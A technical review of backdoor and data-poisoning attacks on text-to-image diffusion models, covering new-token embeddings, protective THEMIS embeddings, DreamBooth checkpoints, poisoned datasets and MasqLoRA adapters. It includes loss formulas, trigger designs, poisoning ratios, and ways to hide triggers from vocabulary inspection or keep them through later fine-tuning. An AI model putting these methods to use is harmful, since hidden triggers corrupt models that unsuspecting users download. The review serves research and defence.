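The attacker can avoid this step by distributing a complete model, the situation Huang and colleagues had in mind. A saved Diffusers model includes its own tokeniser and text encoder, which already contain the new entry, so the user sees no separate embedding and runs no extra command. This hides the backdoor better, but the attacker now has to persuade people to replace their whole generator, as with BadT2I and EvilEdit. The attacker also loses most of the advantage of a small file, because users must download several gigabytes instead of three kilobytes.

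Embeddings also work less well on models other than the one they were made for, even closely related ones, according to the AUTOMATIC1111 wiki. Another guide, *Textual Inversion*, for a set of training scripts, lists support for Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and SDXL but not for the newer FLUX, SD3 or Lumina, for which it recommends LoRA or full fine-tuning. A new-token attack therefore mostly threatens people who still use the older generators.

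### Inspecting the vocabulary

Huang and colleagues are pessimistic about defence. Victims who cannot see inside the model have no clue to the trigger and cannot try every possible word. If victims do have the model, the trigger must be somewhere in its vocabulary. Huang and colleagues say that testing the new entries "seems effective", but they argue that victims do not know which entries are new and that tens of thousands of entries are too many to search.

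They are right about online services, where users see only the finished pictures. Their second argument is much weaker for a downloaded model, because the original vocabulary is public and a short program can compare it with the model's vocabulary and print any additions. The guide to the training scripts also explains how users can recognise their own new words, which have index numbers from 49,408 upwards.

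The usual file layout makes the search even easier. In lansinuote's *diffusion.2.textual_inversion*, a complete model on Hugging Face, the tokeniser's main vocabulary takes up 1.06 megabytes, but the added tokens are in a separate 25-byte file that a person could read at a glance.

After the comparison, the defender has to generate a few images with each addition to find out what it does, which is little work for one or two new words. An addition such as "beautiful car" would be suspicious even before this test, since a model that can already draw beautiful cars doesn't need a special entry for them. A careful defender would also compare the old rows of the embedding table with the original, because someone could have changed the vectors of existing words without changing the word list.

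Inspection would probably catch the attack as Huang and colleagues designed it, but it would miss an embedding whose openly documented word produces what its maker promised except when a particular second word appears in the same prompt.

### Embeddings that refuse certain prompts

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *THEMIS*, built embeddings of this kind, but to prevent abuse. In their example, a creator publishes an embedding of the Eiffel Tower, and someone could download it to generate fake news pictures of the tower on fire. The creator cannot filter that person's prompts or choose their base model, so any restriction has to be inside the embedding.

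Huang and colleagues' attack makes the new word itself the trigger. Wu and colleagues instead leave the new word, here written $S_*$, as an honest activation word and use a list of misuse words as triggers. If the prompt combines $S_*$ with "on fire", the generator should draw a harmless preset image, such as a red teapot. They train the vector with two terms:

$$v_*=\arg\min_v\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(y(v)))\big\rVert_2^2\Big]+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z^{(i)}_t,t,c(y(v)\oplus w_i))\big\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

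The first term is the ordinary textual inversion loss on pictures of the tower, with noisy latents $z_t$ and captions $y(v)$ that contain the vector $v$. In the second term, $w_i$ is one of $N$ misuse words, $\oplus$ adds it to the caption, and $z^{(i)}_t$ comes from the preset image for that word. The constant $\lambda$ balances keeping the embedding useful against enforcing the restriction.

One vector can support both behaviours because the text encoder mixes $S_*$ with the words around it, so the denoiser receives a different encoding when the prompt contains "on fire". Training searches for a vector whose encoding represents "Eiffel Tower" in most prompts and "teapot" when $S_*$ is next to a listed word.

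Calculating the second term for every word is slow. With ten words, training took nearly 5.5 times as long as usual. Wu and colleagues save time by using only some of the misuse words at each step or by turning a random share of the ordinary examples into misuse examples. They also group synonyms and give each group its own preset image, so that synonyms do not pull the vector towards different images.

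#### How well the restriction works

Wu and colleagues tested four types of misuse on the original latent diffusion model and on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They recruited 100 people, who were not told the study's purpose, to judge whether images matched the misuse prompts. The protection success rate is the share of images that did not match.

| Type of misuse | Latent diffusion, ordinary embedding | Latent diffusion, protected | Stable Diffusion 2.1, ordinary embedding | Stable Diffusion 2.1, protected |
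|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 3% | 99% | 25% | 98% |
| Sexual material | 8% | 100% | 47% | 97% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 100% | 33% | 95% |
| Shocking content | 2% | 100% | 14% | 100% |

The columns for ordinary embeddings provide a baseline, because a generator often fails to follow a prompt even without protection. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, almost half of the sexual prompts failed this way. The improvement over the baseline is still large in every row.

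Performance in normal use declined only slightly. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the CLIP similarity between generated images and the real subject rose from 0.812 to 0.813 in the deception case. The largest drop was from 0.850 to 0.796, for the embedding protected against sexual material.

The restriction also covered wordings that were not in the training captions. It worked in 99% to 100% of images when Wu and colleagues moved "on fire" elsewhere in the prompt or shortened it to "fire", and in 89% to 95% when they misspelt the misuse words. An embedding with three groups of words and three preset images had success rates of 94%, 96% and 100%. The vector was then near its capacity, and some images merged the presets, with an alarm clock or an elephant statue taking on the shape of the red teapot.

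#### Attempts to remove it

Some embeddings consist of several vectors, so a user might try to remove the restriction by deleting one. In Wu and colleagues' tests, protection stayed between 91% and 99% after a deletion, and the likeness to the subject got worse. Adding random noise to the embedding reduced protection to about 93% at its lowest, and larger amounts of noise also spoiled the likeness.

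Wu and colleagues next fine-tuned a protected embedding on clean pictures generated with that same embedding, which hardly affected the restriction. They suggest that the embedding already reproduced those pictures well, so there was little error for training to correct. This explanation is plausible and would apply equally to a malicious backdoor. Further training on innocent examples does not necessarily remove a hidden response, because those examples never activate it.

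The restriction also worked on modified generators. After Wu and colleagues used LoRA to train Stable Diffusion 2 on prohibited images, the protection rate was 96%, compared with 1% for an ordinary embedding. On Openjourney, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was 98%, compared with 3%. They attribute the first result to the text encoder, which the LoRA training had left largely unchanged. They also tried replacing the misuse words with optimised substitutes. Some of these avoided the restriction, but the pictures no longer showed the protected subject.

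All of these tests assume a user who cannot train their own embedding. This assumption is reasonable for a private person whose photographs are hard to find, but much less reasonable for the Eiffel Tower, which anyone can photograph.

#### The same method in other hands

An attacker could replace the misuse words with innocent ones and the teapot with something harmful. This would answer the objection about loading, since victims would choose the embedding for its advertised subject and willingly type its activation word. People already routinely load strangers' embeddings. Hugging Face describes EasyNegative, an embedding used to steer images away from common flaws, as widely used. Comparing vocabularies would reveal only the documented word.

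Wu and colleagues' results do not show how well such an attack would work. Their protection rate counts any image that fails to match the misuse prompt, even a botched one, whereas an attacker needs a recognisable target to appear. They make this distinction themselves, and they accept poor preset images because a distorted teapot protects the tower as well as a perfect one. The average CLIP similarity between the triggered images and the preset was 0.68 to 0.75 for protected embeddings and 0.49 to 0.56 for ordinary ones. The preset clearly had an effect, but these averages cannot be converted into an attack success rate.

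The method has further limits as a safeguard. It depends on a list of words, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it blocks every harmful prompt. It also sometimes blocks harmless prompts, and longer lists make the embedding work less well in normal use. If the creator does not mention the restriction, honest users who trigger it will get a teapot with no explanation. The creator has to build in the safeguard from the start, using the original pictures, so a sharing site cannot add it to an embedding already uploaded. It therefore protects only subjects whose creators thought about misuse before publishing.

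## DreamBooth backdoors in retrained checkpoints

Unlike a textual inversion backdoor, a DreamBooth backdoor adds no vocabulary entry that a defender could find by comparing word lists. The attacker leaves the tokeniser and text encoder unchanged and retrains the denoiser to generate the wrong images for existing tokens. Huang and colleagues call this a "legacy-token" attack and advise against it because, in their tests, it worked less reliably than the new-token attack and ruined much of the model's ordinary output.

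### Why the trigger works only some of the time

The tokeniser splits "[V]" into three tokens already in its vocabulary: an opening bracket, the letter V and a closing bracket. Because the text encoder is frozen, it always turns "[V] car" into the same array of numbers, probably close to the one for "car". The attacker pairs this caption with pictures of, for example, one particular dog, and training adjusts the denoiser until it generates images of that dog from the caption.

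In benign use, the denoiser already draws dogs for "[V] dog" and only has to learn what distinguishes this particular dog. When an attacker pairs "[V] car" with pictures of a dog, the denoiser has to stop drawing cars for that phrase while still drawing them for "car" alone. Huang and colleagues argue that "[V] car" is therefore pulled towards both concepts, so the model sometimes draws a car and sometimes the dog.

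Every training picture captioned "[V] car" shows the dog, so training on them does not teach the model to draw a car for that caption. When it does draw one, that comes from what the denoiser learned earlier. Whether a picture shows the dog or a car probably depends on the random noise it starts from, because the first denoising steps largely determine what it will show.

### Success by phrase and target

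Huang and colleagues used the same phrases, targets and CLIP test as for the new-token attack, which had succeeded at least 99% of the time.

| Target | Success with "[V] car" | Success with "[V] fridge" |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 85% | 89% |
| Can | 99% | 100% |
| Clock | 74% | 98% |
| Bowl of berries | 44% | 100% |
| Dog | 77% | 100% |

Ten further targets gave 72% to 100% with "[V] car" and 98% to 100% with "[V] fridge". The averages over all fifteen targets are 85% and 99%, respectively. Huang and colleagues do not explain why the fridge phrase did better, and simple competition between the noun and the target would not predict the difference.

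The two phrases also differed when Huang and colleagues replaced some of the six dog pictures used for training with pictures of ordinary cars or fridges. The success rate for "[V] car" fell from 77% to 15% with five dog pictures and to 3% with four. For "[V] fridge", it was 100% with four dog pictures and 60% with three. With only one or two, the attack almost never worked for either phrase.

The only evidence for triggers made of everyday words is sample images. Huang and colleagues trained a model to associate "beautiful car" with pictures of a dog, and the phrase sometimes produced the dog. But the training also changed the images that "beautiful" and "car" produced separately. The new-token version of the same trigger didn't affect either word, because it gave the phrase its own token. In a retrained denoiser, the phrase is only a combination of two common words, so the training affects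 both.

### Damage to ordinary prompts

Huang and colleagues measured the side effects with the same seven plain words they used for the new-token attack. Recognition was almost perfect for the clean model, but for the DreamBooth models it averaged from 6% for fridges to 43% for dogs. FID was between 6 and 18 for the clean model and averaged between 67 and 95 for the DreamBooth models.

These averages leave out each model's own target category. The conference version of Huang and colleagues' paper includes it, and the highest average rises to 54% because the models drew their targets' categories almost perfectly. In the model that tied "[V] fridge" to a dog, plain "dog" gave a recognisable dog every time, while the other six words gave the right object in 0% to 5% of images. A model that drew its dog for nearly any prompt would be expected to give these results, and it would score 100% for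 attack success without needing the trigger. Huang and colleagues did not report a false activation rate, so the near-perfect results for "[V] fridge" are weak evidence of a working backdoor.

In the model with the berry-bowl target, CLIP classified 56% of the "[V] car" images as closer to a car than to a bowl, but it classified only 1% of the images for plain "car" as cars. This is odd, because if the model had kept an intact concept of a car that competed with the bowl, the plain word should have produced cars easily. The two tests may have given CLIP different sets of classes to choose from, which would make the comparison inexact.

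The sample images show much less damage than these measurements. In one set, plain "car" and "dog" still produced cars and dogs after training on "[V] car". The sample prompts place the object on a road, whereas the measured prompts contain only "a photo of" and the word. Very short prompts probably resemble the training captions more closely, so they may show the most damage.

### Prior preservation

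DreamBooth already has a remedy for this kind of damage, the class term in its loss, usually called prior preservation. For a backdoor on "[V] car", the full loss would be

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{[V] car}})\big\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\big\lVert\epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'},t',c_{\text{car}})\big\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

The noisy latent $z_t$ in the first term comes from a target picture. The latent $z'_{t'}$ in the second term comes from a picture of an ordinary car that the original model generated before training, and it has its own noise $\epsilon'$ and time step $t'$. If the denoiser starts to generate the target for plain "car", the second term grows and training corrects the error.

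The term directly protects only the class noun. It indirectly protects other nouns, such as "backpack" and "clock", because a denoiser that must still generate cars cannot learn to generate the target for every prompt.

Huang and colleagues write that they followed the default settings of Hugging Face's DreamBooth implementation and never mention prior preservation. Their results suggest that they trained without it. Prior preservation should have protected the class noun more than any other word, but plain "car" produced a recognisable car in at most 24% of images from any "[V] car" model, and plain "fridge" produced a fridge in at most 2% of images from any "[V] fridge" model.

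Other studies found much less damage. In *PersGuard*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) ran Huang and colleagues' attack on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as a baseline. FID rose from 12.37 to 13.73 on general prompts and from 10.22 to 15.33 on prompts about the classes involved. In the EvilEdit comparison, FID rose by about five points, which also suggests moderate harm. Neither test focused on single words as Huang and colleagues' test did, but a model that could draw almost nothing except its target would have scored far worse on both.

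Liu and colleagues also trained their own backdoors with and without a preservation term. They used DINO, a recognition network, to score how closely the altered model's images for ordinary class prompts resembled the clean model's. Adding the term raised the similarity from 0.91 to 0.94 in one version and from 0.87 to 0.95 in another. Even without the term, their models kept most of their ordinary behaviour, possibly because the training used varied prompts rather than one short caption.

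In *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed ten altered target pictures with three ordinary ones, which the clean model had generated from the same prompt without the trigger word. After training, FID improved slightly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 26.40 to 24.32, and worsened by about two points on SDXL and on FLUX.1, a newer and larger generator. The backdoor worked in all ten test images for each of their detailed targets.

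Including clean pairs in the training set does not guarantee that a backdoored model's ordinary output stays intact. Dai and colleagues had subtly altered their target pictures so that CLIP rated them closer to the trigger prompt. When they used unaltered pictures on SDXL with the same three clean pairs, two of the three backdoors with detailed targets failed their test of ordinary output in every image. They also trained small LoRAs, which may do less damage than retraining the whole denoiser.

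Huang and colleagues' training set-up, rather than DreamBooth itself, therefore probably caused most of the damage they found. Retraining their ten models with the class term would test this directly, but none of these studies did so. The term might also lower the attack's success rate, since it trains the denoiser to draw cars for an encoding very near the trigger's. *Beyond the False Trade-off* (2026) describes an extreme case of this with a different safeguard, elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that matter for existing behaviour. In models already adapted to a style with LoRA, a strong, fixed penalty could reduce attack success to zero, but a penalty that adjusted during training preserved both the style and the backdoor.

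### What a full checkpoint changes

An attacker who retrains the denoiser normally publishes a full checkpoint. The denoiser of Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone is about 3.4 gigabytes at four bytes per weight, or 1.7 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

Users of a backdoored DreamBooth checkpoint have no separate file to remove. A user who distrusts a LoRA can unload it or set its strength to zero and compare the images, but a checkpoint has no such setting, and switching to another one means losing the style or subject the user wanted. Comparing vocabularies doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because the trigger consists of tokens that were already in the vocabulary. A defender can subtract the original weights from the new ones, but harmless retraining also changes weights throughout the denoiser, so a difference is weak evidence of a backdoor.

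Hobbyists often make a new checkpoint by averaging the weights of two others. An equal merge of a backdoored checkpoint with its clean original halves every weight change the attacker made. Whether the trigger still works at half strength depends on the backdoor, as it does with merged adapters. The person who downloads the merge may not know which models went into it.

In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study the effects of several people independently putting backdoors into one line of checkpoints. They note that contributors on Hugging Face and Civitai often fine-tune, merge and re-upload models, whereas earlier attacks assumed one attacker and one unchanging release. If two attackers tie the same concept to different targets, training pulls the concept in incompatible directions. The cross-attention patterns of different backdoors can also overlap, so that parts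 of the picture respond to the wrong words. These conflicts lower image quality and make the earlier backdoors less reliable.

This crowding gives users some accidental protection, but an attacker can plan for it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues search for rare triggers that are close in meaning to their targets and have little effect on other concepts. They then train on ordinary examples and examples that teach the model when a trigger should have no effect. With eight attackers and 500 pairs of concepts in one model, they report about 95% attack success and good images from ordinary prompts.

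### Whether the backdoor survives further training

People often download a checkpoint to personalise it. Huang and colleagues describe but do not test a hypothetical case in which a pet owner teaches a backdoored model "[V] dog" and then asks for the dog on a lawn, not knowing that the phrase for the lawn is a trigger.

Liu and colleagues tested a related one, with a protective purpose. They want a company to release a generator that refuses to learn certain people or objects. If someone trains it with DreamBooth on protected photographs of a dog, it should draw a rabbit in the dog's place, and it should learn any other dog normally. They first checked whether existing backdoors would survive such training:

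| Backdoor in the model before DreamBooth | Similarity to the user's subject afterwards | Similarity to the backdoor's target afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Huang and colleagues' attack | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| EvilEdit | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| BadT2I, object version | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| PersGuard, object version | 0.30 | 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that personalisation effectively erases the earlier backdoors. This is roughly right for Huang and colleagues' attack, since the model generated the user's subject almost as faithfully as a clean model would. BadT2I, however, kept more of its effect than this conclusion implies.

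When Liu and colleagues plant the PersGuard backdoor, they add a loss term that trains the model on the protected photographs with the caption the user is likely to choose. When the user later trains on those photographs, little error is left to correct, so the weights change less and the backdoor survives. Without this term, similarity to the target dropped from 0.94 to 0.76.

The rehearsal has to match the user's fine-tuning. When the user chose a different identifier, class name and caption, similarity to the protected subject rose from 0.24 to 0.78, so most of the protection was lost. Planting the backdoor with many different wordings reduced the similarity to 0.53, or to 0.56 when the user also had photographs that Liu and colleagues had not trained on. PersGuard worked about as well against DreamBooth stored as a LoRA as against full retraining. It was much weaker against textual inversion,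 which leaves the denoiser unchanged and searches for a new vector that can partly avoid the phrase that triggers the backdoor.

An attacker could hardly practice on a stranger's pet beforehand, though practicing on a celebrity's face would be feasible. But these tests are also unusually hard on a backdoor, because the user retrains the trigger phrase itself with new pictures. In Huang and colleagues' scenario, the trigger is a phrase about a lawn, and the owner's captions never mention a lawn. Training on "[V] dog" would disturb that backdoor much less, so it would probably survive better. However, Liu and colleagues' users trained for only a sixth as many steps as it took to plant the backdoor, and longer training might remove more of it.

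The victim's training method may also matter. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), a study of language models, reports that full fine-tuning removes more of a backdoor than LoRA does because it can overwrite the weights that link trigger and target. Even if a LoRA suppresses a backdoor in an image generator, the backdoor returns in full when the user unloads the LoRA.

### When someone else has poisoned the pictures

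In all these cases, the attacker trains the model. An honest person can also fine-tune a clean model on pictures that an attacker has prepared. This is difficult with a folder of six photographs, so the published attacks target larger collections that people download and train on without looking at every image.

*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack called SilentBadDiffusion. The attacker owns the copyright in a picture and wants someone else's model to reproduce it, in order to sue. Because the picture itself would be easy to spot in the training set, the attacker divides it into about five recognisable elements, gives each a descriptive phrase and has an image generator paint a new scene around each one. Every poisoned picture matches its caption, and none is a close copy of the original. After training, a prompt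 that combines all the phrases can make the model recombine the elements.

That prompt is the trigger, and the attack does not work without it. An ordinary user is unlikely to write it, so the main victim is the person or company that trained the model.

Wang, Shen and colleagues repeated the attack on 20 copyrighted pictures in each of two settings and counted an image as a copy if a copy-detection network scored it above 0.5. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a collection of Pokémon pictures, the trigger produced copies in 9% of images when 5% of the training set was poisoned, and in 37% when 15% was. For pictures from the Midjourney generator, with general web images as the clean data, the rates were 17% and 55%. Later versions of Stable Diffusion were mostly easier to attack. At 10% poisoning, the Pokémon rate rose from 9% for version 1.1 to 33% for version 1.4, then fell to 31% for version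 1.5. The researchers attribute the trend to later versions being better at combining several things in one picture, which the attack relies on.

They also report success with only 0.2% of the data poisoned, or about 118 poisoned pictures among 60,000 clean ones. The trigger produced a copy in 1.13% of images. That may be enough for a lawsuit, but the backdoor would be of little use for most other purposes. With six poisoned pictures among 10,000 clean ones, they got no copies.

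The Silent Branding Attack makes an image generator add a logo to its pictures without a trigger. Jang and colleagues use DreamBooth to teach a generator the logo, then use that generator to find places in existing pictures where the logo looks natural and paint it in. They poisoned a general collection of Midjourney images and a set of tarot cards meant for teaching a style, and fine-tuned SDXL on each with LoRA. When every training picture carried the logo, it appeared in 45% of new images from the model trained on the Midjourney images and 40% from the one trained on the tarot cards. With a quarter of the pictures poisoned, the rates were 11% and 14%.

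They also tried adding a trigger, using the Midjourney collection. In one version, they put a stock phrase about image quality in the captions of the poisoned pictures. In the other, they painted the logo only into pictures of one everyday object.

| Share of training pictures poisoned | Logo rate, no trigger | Logo rate, stock phrase as trigger | Logo rate, everyday object as trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
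| 1% | not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 100% | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |

With a trigger, Jang and colleagues poisoned only 5% of the pictures and got about the same result as poisoning all of them without one. Both triggers are things people type all the time, so an attacker would lose few potential victims by requiring one.

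Human reviewers rejected few of the poisoned pictures as manipulated. When GPT-4o checked pictures one at a time, it flagged the poisoned ones only slightly more often than the originals. It found the repeated logo when Jang and colleagues showed it several pictures together, so anyone checking a downloaded collection should compare the pictures with one another. If nobody notices the logo, it can spread beyond the first model. When Jang and colleagues trained a second model on images from a poisoned one, its pictures also contained the logo.

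## LoRA backdoors and the conflict between similar prompts

Ordinary LoRA training on false captions can almost completely fail to implant a backdoor. Lyu and colleagues trained a LoRA for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a mixture of car images captioned "car" and images of something else, such as a cat, falsely captioned "cool car". They wanted the adapter to draw a car for "a photo of a car" and a cat for "a photo of a cool car". The triggered prompt produced the target in only 5.4% of images, and in 4.9% on SDXL.

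They then changed the training objective, and success rose to 99.8% and 99.6%. They call the new method MasqLoRA, short for Masquerade-LoRA.

### Why ordinary training fails

Lyu and colleagues call the obstacle "semantic conflict". The text encoder gives captions for "car" and "cool car" similar encodings because both describe a car. The clean pairs train the adapter to draw a car from one encoding, while the poisoned pairs train it to draw a cat from a nearly identical one. They compare a low-rank update to a low-pass filter, which keeps smooth changes and removes sharp ones. On this view, a LoRA easily learns a change that affects all car prompts but has difficulty learning one that affects only a single prompt.

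A simplified model shows why the similarity matters. Suppose that one layer multiplies each caption's encoding by a weight update, that both captions occur equally often, and that their encodings have length one and cosine similarity $c$. Gradient descent on a squared error then learns what the two captions' responses have in common faster than what separates them, by a factor of

$$\frac{1+c}{1-c}.$$

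If $c$ is 0.95, a value chosen only for illustration, the common part develops 39 times as fast as the difference. If $c$ is 0.6, it develops 4 times as fast. This model doesn't limit the rank of the update, so similar captions would slow training even without LoRA's restrictions.

The adapter treats the two captions as the same until it learns to tell them apart. In Lyu and colleagues' training set, 30% of the samples were poisoned, so this shared caption would mostly be paired with pictures of cars. The 5.4% therefore resembles Huang and colleagues' results with diluted training sets, where attacks almost never worked when two of the six pictures were target pictures.

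It is less clear how much of the failure comes from low rank. Chen and colleagues had a success rate of only 0% to 1% with ordinary poisoning of LoRAs, which they attribute to both low rank and the small amount of data. In one of their own attack scenarios, success rose from near zero at rank 4 to over 95% at rank 32, which suggests capacity can matter a great deal.

Other results suggest that LoRA's low rank is only part of the explanation. In *T-LoRA*, Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues (2025) found that LoRAs trained on single subjects often used far fewer independent directions than their nominal rank allowed. Those LoRAs had capacity to spare, though they had only one task to learn. Huang and colleagues also saw "beautiful car" interfere with "beautiful" and "car" when they retrained a whole denoiser, which has no low-rank limit. Wu and colleagues stored a response to particular word combinations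 in a textual inversion embedding, which is far smaller than any LoRA, though their trigger words, such as "on fire", probably change a caption's encoding more than "cool" does.

Whether a LoRA backdoor works also depends on its target. Jang and colleagues' logo backdoors often worked in ordinary LoRAs, probably because a picture can contain both a logo and the subject of the prompt. The conflict is probably worst when two similar captions have to produce incompatible pictures. Lyu and colleagues attribute the conflict to training gradients that pull in opposite directions, but their evidence is the adapter's failure, not measurements of the gradients.

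### Moving the trigger away from its old meaning

The base model's denoiser can already draw a cat from the encoding of "cat". If the text encoder gave the trigger "cool car" a similar encoding, the denoiser would have little left to learn. MasqLoRA therefore adapts the text encoder as well as the denoiser, and trains the encoder to move the trigger's encoding toward that of "cat".

This idea is older than LoRA backdoors. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) trained one copy of the text encoder and left another unchanged. The trained copy learned to give a triggered prompt the encoding that the unchanged copy gave the target, while a second loss term kept its encodings of ordinary prompts close to the originals. EvilEdit instead leaves the trigger's encoding alone and changes how the denoiser processes it.

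MasqLoRA's version has two parts, one that pulls the trigger towards the target and one that pushes it away from the benign concept:

$$L_{\text{con}}=(1-s_p)^2+(1+s_n)^2.$$

Here $s_p$ is the cosine similarity between the trigger's encoding in the adapted encoder and the target's encoding in the clean one. $s_n$ is the similarity between the same trigger encoding and the clean encoder's encoding of the benign concept. This is a contrastive loss because it moves the trigger's encoding toward the target's and away from the benign concept's. The loss applies only to the poisoned pairs.

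The loss would be zero if the trigger pointed in exactly the same direction as the target ($s_p=1$) and exactly opposite to the benign concept ($s_n=-1$). Both are possible only if the target and the benign concept are themselves opposites, and "cat" and "car" are not. Suppose instead that their encodings have a cosine similarity of 0.6, which is an angle of about 53 degrees. The trigger starts close to "car" and can rotate through "cat" and out the other side:

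| Direction of the trigger's encoding | $s_p$ | $s_n$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the benign concept | 0.60 | 1.00 | 4.16 |
| Same as the target | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.56 |
| 20 degrees past the target | 0.94 | 0.29 | 1.67 |
| 63 degrees past the target | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.61 |

An exact alias of the target has a loss of $(1-1)^2+(1+0.6)^2=2.56$. Turning the trigger's encoding 20 degrees from the target's, away from the benign one, barely reduces its similarity to the target, since the first bracket grows only from 0 to 0.06. But it makes the trigger much less similar to the benign concept, so the loss falls to about 1.67. The loss is lowest at about 63 degrees, where the trigger's encoding points along the difference between the target's encoding and the benign one, roughly "cat minus car".

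Lyu and colleagues intend the loss to make the trigger a precise alias of the target, but in this example, and whenever the two concepts are not exact opposites, the formula's minimum is not at the target. The full training objective adds the usual denoising loss, which would discourage an extreme overshoot because the encoding still has to produce a cat. The denoiser's part of the LoRA trains at the same time and can adjust to wherever the trigger ends up. Lyu and colleagues do not report the final values of $s_p$ and $s_n$, so how far a real trigger overshoots is unknown.

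Some overshoot may help. In the simplified model above, a trigger that exactly matched the target would have a cosine of 0.6 with "car", and the denoiser would learn the common part of the two responses 4 times as fast as the difference. Overshooting the target by 20 degrees would lower the cosine to 0.29 and the factor to 1.8.

### Extra weight on early denoising

MasqLoRA also changes how much each poisoned picture counts in training. The usual loss treats all noise levels alike. For poisoned pairs, Lyu and colleagues multiply it by

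$$w(t)=1+\alpha\,\frac{t}{T},$$

where $t$ is the time step, $T$ is its maximum and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. Honest pairs keep a weight of 1. If $\alpha$ were 1, a poisoned picture would count twice as much at the noisiest step as it would with no noise. The noisiest steps come first during generation, so the extra weight falls on the steps that largely decide whether the picture becomes a car or a cat.

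Soboleva and colleagues' experiments support this reasoning, although their purpose was to stop LoRAs from memorising their training pictures. They trained separate LoRAs for SDXL on different ranges of noise. The LoRA trained on only the noisiest fifth of the steps quickly learned to reproduce the training picture's pose and background. The one trained on the middle range captured details but lost the overall shape. For example, a boot kept its fittings but became shorter. The one trained on only the least noisy half followed prompts best but could not reproduce the subject accurately.

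Memorising a layout is a fault in a personalised model, because the subject appears in the same pose every time. An attacker can tolerate this much better, because the backdoor only has to produce a recognisable target. The noisiest steps matter most for that, so extra training on them strengthens the backdoor.

### Success with object adapters

Lyu and colleagues tested a cat, a dog and a plane as targets, always with "car" as the benign concept. For each target they generated 5,000 images from the plain prompt and 5,000 from the triggered one. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each image showed the target. Each result in the table is an average over the three targets, given first for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then for SDXL.

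| Adapter | Attack success | CLIP score on plain prompts | Parameters in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign LoRA | 0% / 0% | 32.36 / 32.61 | 11 / 140 |
| LoRA with ordinary training on poisoned data | 5.4% / 4.9% | 32.26 / 32.31 | 15 / 180 |
| MasqLoRA | 99.8% / 99.6% | 31.42 / 32.01 | 28 / 210 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the successful adapter has nearly twice as many parameters as the failed one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new loss. The SDXL result is more convincing because MasqLoRA is only about a sixth larger there and the gap in success is just as wide. At two bytes per parameter, the larger adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 would take up about 56 megabytes. This is a normal size for a LoRA, so a user could not identify the backdoor from the file size.

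EvilEdit reached 98.3% in the same comparison, so MasqLoRA's main advantage is that it fits in an adapter.

MasqLoRA did slightly worse than the benign LoRA on ordinary pictures. Its CLIP score was about 0.9 points lower on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 points lower on SDXL. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its images differed from the benign LoRA's by an average LPIPS of 0.118. The LoRA whose backdoor had failed differed by 0.117, so most of the difference probably comes from training a separate adapter and very little from the working backdoor.

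The 99.8% rate is less general than it may look given the number of images. All the triggered images came from one prompt, "a photo of a cool car", and differed only in their starting noise. With 15,000 images, the rate is very precise for that prompt, but it can't be used to predict what happens when "cool" and "car" are separated or appear in the middle of a long description of a street at night.

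Gemini also checked only for the category, so any cat counted as a match. This criterion suits the method, which moves the trigger towards a concept the text encoder already represents. As with EvilEdit, a target without a name would first need its own encoding.

### Hidden functions in style adapters

In a second set of tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Lyu and colleagues hid prohibited content in adapters for artistic styles. They tried six styles, including oil painting and pixel art, with six categories of sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing images. The trigger was a stock phrase about image quality, placed in the same prompt as the style's name.

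Success rates ranged from 75.1% to 88.1% over the 36 combinations and averaged about 81%. No style or category was consistently easier or harder. The lower rates may partly reflect the scoring, since it is easier for a judge to recognise a plane than to decide whether a painting belongs to a broad category such as horror. A style also affects the entire picture, so it may interfere with the hidden content throughout.

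Lyu and colleagues write that the backdoor did not noticeably degrade the styles. However, they report CLIP scores for ordinary style prompts, which range from 28.60 to 31.57, only for backdoored adapters. Without scores for clean adapters in the same six styles, a reader cannot tell how much the backdoor reduced quality.

A stock phrase about quality is a risky trigger for an attacker who wants the adapter to produce disturbing images. Such phrases are so common in prompts that many users would soon see the images, and some would complain. A common trigger works better with an inconspicuous target, such as a brand of car that nobody would think to question.

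### Which parts of the method matter

Lyu and colleagues varied four settings of the object attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5: the rank, the length of training, the weight of the contrastive loss and the extra weight on early denoising.

Without the contrastive loss, the otherwise unchanged method had a low success rate. This is better evidence that the loss helps than the comparison with the smaller adapter that failed. Increasing the loss's weight raised the success rate sharply until it levelled off. Beyond that point the side effects grew, and plain "car" prompts began to produce cats. The attacker therefore still faces a milder form of the original conflict, because the backdoor has to change the output for one phrase without changing it for a similar, benign one.

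The extra weight on early denoising mattered less. It mostly made the target clearer in triggered images and affected attack success only indirectly. Lyu and colleagues had already reached nearly perfect success in their rank tests with much less extra weight. Too much worsened FID and reduced success.

With longer training, attack success also levelled off, and FID improved at first but then worsened as the adapter overfitted. Among the ranks tested, a moderate one gave the best balance of attack success and image quality, so the attack does not depend on an unusually large adapter.

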